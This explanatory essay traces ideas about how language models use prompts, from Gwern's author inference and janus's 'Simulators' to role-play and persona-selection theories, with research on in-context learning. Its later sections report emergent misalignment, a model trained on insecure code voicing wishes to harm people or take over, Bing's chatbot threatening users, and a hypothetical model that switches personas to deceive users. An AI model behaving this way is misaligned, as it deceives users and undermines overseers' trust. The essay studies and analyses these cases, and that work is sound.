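Gwern offers a simple explanation of why writing out the steps helps. If a problem has n steps and GPT-3 gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole problem right with probability pⁿ. Doing so raises p by making each step easier. With five steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. He also suggests that GPT-3 didn't write out steps unprompted because people seldom show their working in ordinary text, so a model that imitates them goes straight to an answer.

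Task location partly explains the effect, since the phrase "splitting it into steps" points to a habit that GPT-3 could have learned from worked solutions. But the steps also let the model do a calculation that wouldn't fit into a single pass, which task location doesn't explain.

### A language that GPT-3 had never seen

One of the paper's authors later used an invented language, Roish, as an example of a task that is easier to demonstrate than to describe. Every Roish word ends in "ro", so "Writing about language models is fun" becomes "Writingro aboutro languagero modelsro isro funro". The example is newer than GPT-3, so GPT-3's training data can't have included it. If a model turns "The weather is lovely!" into "Thero weatherro isro lovelyro!", it must have got the ending from the prompt.

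GPT-3 had to get the word ending from the prompt, and most people would call that learning. A defender of task location could reply that GPT-3 already knew the general game of adding something to every word, from children's secret languages, and that the example only located the game. But if every new task counts as an old one with different details, no result could count against task location. Researchers can test the claim only when they know which tasks appeared in a model's training data.

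Roish is also a weak test because it has only one ending. A model can get everything right by copying "ro" after each word, without grasping any rule.

### Locating and learning in later research

In 2021 Xie and colleagues turned task location into a theory of few-shot prompting. It works like the author-inference formula with tasks in place of writers. Each task t has a starting probability from training, and the examples change it:

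P(t | examples) ∝ P(t) × P(examples | t)

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a small artificial dataset built to study this, on which transformers and an older kind of network both did better with more and longer examples. The theory has a gap, because a task with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical paper, addresses this partly by breaking a task that never appeared in training into subtasks that did. Roish could be broken down the same way, into copying a word and then adding an ending.

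The best support for task location came from experiments on labels. In a few-shot prompt for classifying film reviews, each example is a review followed by "positive" or "negative". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes work by Min and colleagues (2022) and Pan and colleagues (2023) in which models kept some of their accuracy even when the researchers scrambled the labels. Wrong labels can't teach a model to tell good reviews from bad ones, but they still show that the task is to classify reviews and what the possible answers are. Pan and colleagues called this "task recognition" and distinguished it from "task learning", working out from the examples which labels go with which texts.

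Yang, Cho and Inoue then looked for the two abilities in the attention heads of models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads pushed the prediction towards the set of possible labels, while others pushed it towards the right label in that set. Disabling each kind affected a different ability, so a model can recognise a task and learn from the examples on the same prompt. But many of the tests used familiar tasks such as judging film reviews, where "task learning" may only mean matching the prompt's labels to a distinction the model already knows.

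How much a model learns from examples also depends on its size. *Beyond the Black Box* describes experiments that swapped the labels, so that good reviews were "negative". Smaller models mostly ignored the swap and followed the words' normal meanings. Sufficiently large models could also learn to sort inputs under labels with no relevant meaning. Reynolds and McDonell used two of the smaller GPT-3 models, so their results may understate what the largest one could learn from examples.

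Some researchers train small models only on arithmetic so that they can control exactly which tasks a model was trained on. Each prompt gives pairs of numbers related by y = βx, and the hidden multiplier β is the task. Suppose training used only the multipliers 1, 2 and 3, and a new prompt shows 1 becoming 5 and 2 becoming 10. For an input of 3, a model that can only locate known tasks might pick the nearest multiplier and answer 9, while a model that learns from the examples will answer 15. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers trained on similar problems with several inputs changed from locating known tasks to learning from the examples as the training tasks became more varied.

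This is surprising at first, because a model trained on a fixed list of tasks gets the best training score by assuming that every prompt uses one of them. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation based on kernel methods, which are simpler than neural networks. With little data, the kernel methods learned the average of the training tasks. With more, they found a general solution that also worked on new tasks, and they memorised the list only when given more data still. General solutions can come first because they are simpler. GPT-3's training text is far more varied than any of these lists, so GPT-3 plausibly does some real learning from examples, though arithmetic models can't show how much.

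In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like Roish on full language models, but one in which copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt uses invented endings for four meanings. In one prompt, "small" is -il, "big" is -or, "one" is -um and "many" is -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. The rule gives "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example will write "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so no model can have memorised them.

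Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the answer that followed the rule, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. The eight that followed the rule are good evidence against the strict form of task location, because they combined definitions that existed only in the prompt. The six that copied show that a model can attend closely to a prompt's examples and still learn only something to copy.

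The ability to follow the rule developed late in training. The researchers tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word for the requested meaning began to affect the model's choice more than the closest example did. The model did not beat chance at picking the right form from four until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. In a separate experiment, a smaller model learned to produce the missing form after further training on documents that defined endings and then asked about them, but not after training on ordinary passages that defined a term and used it later. These models had to learn how to learn from a prompt, which is close to what Gwern meant by meta-learning.

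## From imitated writers to simulators

In September 2022 janus published "Simulators", an essay that compares a base model to a law of physics governing a world of text. The essay keeps Gwern's idea that a prompt sets up what the model produces, but drops the idea that the prompt picks a writer from a stock the model learned in training.

### What the documents show about influence

janus's blog has a guide to prompting, adapted from the second half of Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 paper. The guide's author calls that paper "my paper", so at least one of its authors wrote for the blog. The author also urges readers to study Gwern's page and quotes it repeatedly.

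The guide already describes GPT-3 as doing more than imitating writers. It compares GPT-3 to physicist David Deutsch's "virtual reality generator", a machine that works out how an environment will change from one moment to the next. GPT-3 could simulate a meeting of the French Academy of Sciences in 1823, with Laplace and Humboldt present, or produce a page of Google results.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) had meanwhile described language models as "multiverse generators". Each possible next token leads to a different text, so the possible continuations form a tree with the prompt as its trunk. Even with two plausible tokens at each step, 20 steps give more than a million continuations. A related post on janus's blog, recommended in *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, compares this tree to the branching worlds of Hugh Everett's interpretation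 of quantum mechanics and introduces Loom, a program for exploring the branches.

janus knew Gwern's work, and "Simulators" disputes one of his remarks, but nothing here shows that the simulator idea came from him. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, janus developed it over hundreds of hours with GPT-3, first through AI Dungeon and later through OpenAI's API. janus dates most of the thinking to about two years before the essay, which is roughly when Gwern began his page. Some of the resemblance probably comes from both of them using the same model heavily at the same time.

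### The rule and what it produces

In janus's terms, a simulator is a model trained to predict parts of its data from other parts, as GPT-3 predicts each token from the ones before it. A simulacrum is something that appears when the model runs repeatedly on its own output, such as a character, an argument between two characters or a news article. If sₜ is the text after t steps and ~ means "drawn at random from", the sampling loop is:

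xₜ₊₁ ~ P(x | sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by xₜ₊₁

The rule P stays the same throughout, and only the text changes.

janus compares this to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule decides from each cell's neighbours whether it will be alive on the next turn. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that crawls across the grid. The rule produces the crawling, but it would be odd to say that the rule crawls. In the same way, a character in GPT-3's text can want revenge without GPT-3 wanting anything. The model will write the villain and the detective equally readily, and both disappear when the scene ends.

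The distinction also gives a reason for Gwern's slogan about failed prompts. When a student fails an exam, the result reflects the student's knowledge, not the laws of physics that governed the movement of the pen. For janus, a wrong answer from GPT-3 likewise reflects the character that the prompt set up, and a tester can try only a few of the possible characters. *Janus' Simulators* retells one of the essay's examples, in which a user got a poor answer to a question and then a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer it.

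That is a single anecdote, and the comparison with physics is limited. Most of the knowledge GPT-3's characters display is in the model's weights, which are part of the rule, whereas a student's knowledge is in their own brain. janus acknowledges that the rule and the character play different roles in the two cases. If neither the weights nor the prompt contains a fact, no character can reliably give it, and the failure is due to the model.

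### Why a stock of writers isn't enough

janus rejects one way of extending imitation learning to GPT-3, which says that the model learned a collection of agents and that the prompt selects among them. The first reason is that most prompts that produce coherent text never appeared in the training data, so GPT-3 must be able to combine familiar parts into situations nobody had written about. The second is that the prompt grows with every token. If GPT-3 happens to give a stranger a limp, it then has to continue a text that includes the limp, so the character takes shape as the story goes on.

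The argument from new situations is the stronger of the two. The author-inference formula already updates the probability of each writer after every token, so a growing prompt counts only against the idea that the model chooses a writer once and never changes. The formula can also handle new situations if it covers every possible writer, but a model can't store them all. It needs some way to build them from parts, which is what janus was describing.

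Gwern's own experiments fit this view better than the idea that GPT-3 chooses from a fixed stock of writers. In one, he had GPT-3 retell the life of Jane Morland, an orphan from Shoreditch, as Tolkien might have written it. GPT-3 moved her birth to "the land of Shor" and had an elderly dwarf-woman raise her. Gwern never claimed that GPT-3 kept a list of real authors, so janus's correction applies more to a crude reading of author inference than to anything Gwern had written.

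### Whether anyone is playing the roles

According to janus, Gwern remarked in EleutherAI's Discord chat that people who spend a lot of time with GPT come to see it as an agent whose one concern is to play many different roles. janus agreed that GPT role-plays but denied that this requires a role-player.

janus's argument starts from what caring about something usually involves. An agent that cared about predicting text accurately should want text that is easy to predict, and might write dull, repetitive sentences to get it. It should also want to become better at prediction and to avoid being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals would still want many of the same things along the way.

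Training doesn't reward a base model for making later text easier to predict, because the training text already exists and the model's guesses never become part of it.

janus contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. One GAN trained on anime drew characters with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the network could avoid them because it chose the poses. janus would be willing to call a text generator that dodged difficult subjects in this way an agent that wants to role-play accurately.

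Base models have no such incentive, so janus concludes that the player is an unnecessary hypothesis. Janus compares positing a player to saying that physics is an agent who cares about obeying the laws of physics.

This is a good argument against a player who plans ahead. It doesn't rule out one who cares only about getting the current line right, because that player would behave exactly like a simulator. Gwern's published version is close to the second kind. He wrote that GPT-3 cares deeply about role-playing but has "nothing under the mask beyond raw intelligence". janus didn't attribute the stronger view to him, and objected only that his words allowed it. The argument also assumes that training produced a model that does nothing but predict, but a model could acquire a goal even if training didn't reward it.

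After talking to Gwern, janus added in a footnote that Gwern's view was closer to seeing physics as an agent that minimises free energy. A system held at a constant temperature and volume settles into the state with the lowest free energy, so a physicist can describe it as if it were aiming for that state. Some neuroscientists apply a related principle to living things, describing them as acting and perceiving in ways that keep surprise low. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* develops this connection by translating the vocabulary of simulators into that of predictive processing, a theory of how brains predict what they sense.

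janus found Gwern's comparison valuable because it suggests that a model of the world as rich as GPT may have to learn the same kind of goal-directed thinking as an agent. If so, the gap between a simulator and a role-player would be narrower than the essay implies. But the footnote is janus's summary of a conversation, so it is weaker evidence of Gwern's view than his own page.

### The objection from prediction

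Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code and is designed to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose someone chooses a password, computes its hash, and posts the hash followed by the password. This takes the writer almost no effort. But a model reading from left to right sees the hash first, so it would have to reverse the hash function to predict the password.

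He made the same point using the example of an actress who plays someone she knows well. If she correctly guesses which mistakes that person will make, that doesn't mean she is equally prone to them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drew on this argument in a critical review of "Simulators". He thought a simulator should predict a system by working forward through time, and doubted that GPT-4 did this with the minds of the people whose text it predicts. Imitating the person who posted the hash would not reveal the password, because that person knew the password before computing the hash. Habryka expected GPT-4 to also do a lot of ordinary problem-solving, much as an actor might study the period in which a film is set. He had also seen people conclude from the essay that language models could never exceed human ability, because they only simulate humans.

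Defenders replied that Habryka had misidentified what was being simulated. The text moves forward in time, one token per step, and the essay makes no claim about how the network computes each step. On this reading, the hash is not a counterexample, because GPT-4 is just a poor simulator of this kind of text and will write something that looks like a password but doesn't match the hash.

Habryka then asked what calling a model a "simulator" helps predict, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also works through a chess game one position at a time. A defender answered that AlphaZero can't continue a Magnus Carlsen game in his style after the first 20 moves, because its training rewards winning. Another suggested a rule of thumb for base models that amounts to author inference, except that the author can be any process that produces text. Habryka accepted that this rule gives reasonable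 predictions but said it only restates the training task.

The defenders have the better reading of the essay. janus later wrote that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things", and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. It doesn't limit models to human ability, since janus wrote that a system able to predict everyone would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts. But this defence makes the thesis more modest, because the thesis then describes what a base model's output is like and leaves open how the network produces it.

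Yudkowsky's argument has a similar limit. In a review under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader objects that he shows only that the training task is prediction, while his title makes a claim about the trained models. A task can require superhuman prediction even if the model never achieves it, and a model that did achieve it could do so in different ways.

### Role-play without a fixed role

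*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) brought the idea to a wider scientific audience. It cites janus for simulators and Reynolds and McDonell for the multiverse, so the influence here is documented. *Nature* published the paper, to janus's surprise. The paper uses Gwern's word "role-play", but it shares janus's view that the simulator has no goals of its own. It describes a chatbot as "role-play all the way down".

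Their main example is the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and keep it in mind. Shanahan and colleagues say that the chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so many objects remain possible. If the person gives up, the chatbot names one of them. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

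They think the chatbot's character works the same way. The opening prompt leaves many characters possible, and each exchange rules some of them out. This explains why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023 and told others that it loved them. Its training data contained many rejected lovers and rogue AIs, and a conversation could make one of them the most plausible character to continue.

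The account also changes how to interpret a false statement. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, when France won. In their view, it is neither lying nor sincerely mistaken, because it has no beliefs in the literal sense.

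The 20-questions argument is weaker for a chatbot that can write notes hidden from the user, since it could record an object at the start, as Shanahan and colleagues mention. They also limit their account to base models, so it doesn't settle what happens when developers spend a long time training a model to be one particular character.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, take up that case in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they name janus and Shanahan among their forerunners. Their view resembles Gwern's, but they don't list him.

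Their central idea applies author inference to training. We can infer what sort of character would give a particular answer, much as we can infer who would have written a prompt. Training a model to give that answer then makes the Assistant more like that character.

The idea explains a result called emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. It also explains why the effect disappears when the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code. In this example, with invented numbers, the model considers only two possible characters:

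| Character | Starting probability | Chance of insecure code, unasked | Probability afterwards | Chance of insecure code, when asked | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Saboteur | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Insecure code that nobody asked for is strong evidence of a saboteur, but insecure code that the user requested isn't evidence of either character, because both are equally likely to write it.

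Research on models' internal activity gives some support for this. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training had apparently strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned.

Models can also revert to plain text prediction when the chat format is missing. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programmer's notebook file and continued with the file's technical details. The later training had not removed the base model's tendency to infer what kind of document it was in.

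Some failures, however, come from the model rather than the character. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these mistakes to those of an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. This usefully corrects janus's exam comparison, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any out-of-character behaviour to the model's limitations.

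Marks and colleagues also report a result that counts against treating an assistant as a pure simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, cut off just before the result. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model was usually close to even. Claude's preferences don't affect a coin toss, so a model that only predicted the user's text should have been close to even too.

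One explanation is that the Assistant's preferences carry over into everything the model writes. Another is that the model now has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues call the strongest version of the second explanation the "shoggoth" view, after a tentacled alien that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the "operating system" view, at the other extreme, the model only runs the simulation and all the goals belong to the characters. They compare the model in that view to the laws of physics, as janus did.

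This is close to the old dispute about the role-player, but janus's best argument no longer applies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the results, so it can now gain from choosing what to write. Marks and colleagues still think it likely that training mostly reuses characters the model already has, because that is simpler than building a new agent from scratch. Their impression is that their theory didn't become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but they don't give a measurement.

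They also describe a possibility between the two extremes, in which the model has no alien mind but learns to switch characters in a way that serves a goal. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers trained it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know, but the user would still be deceived.
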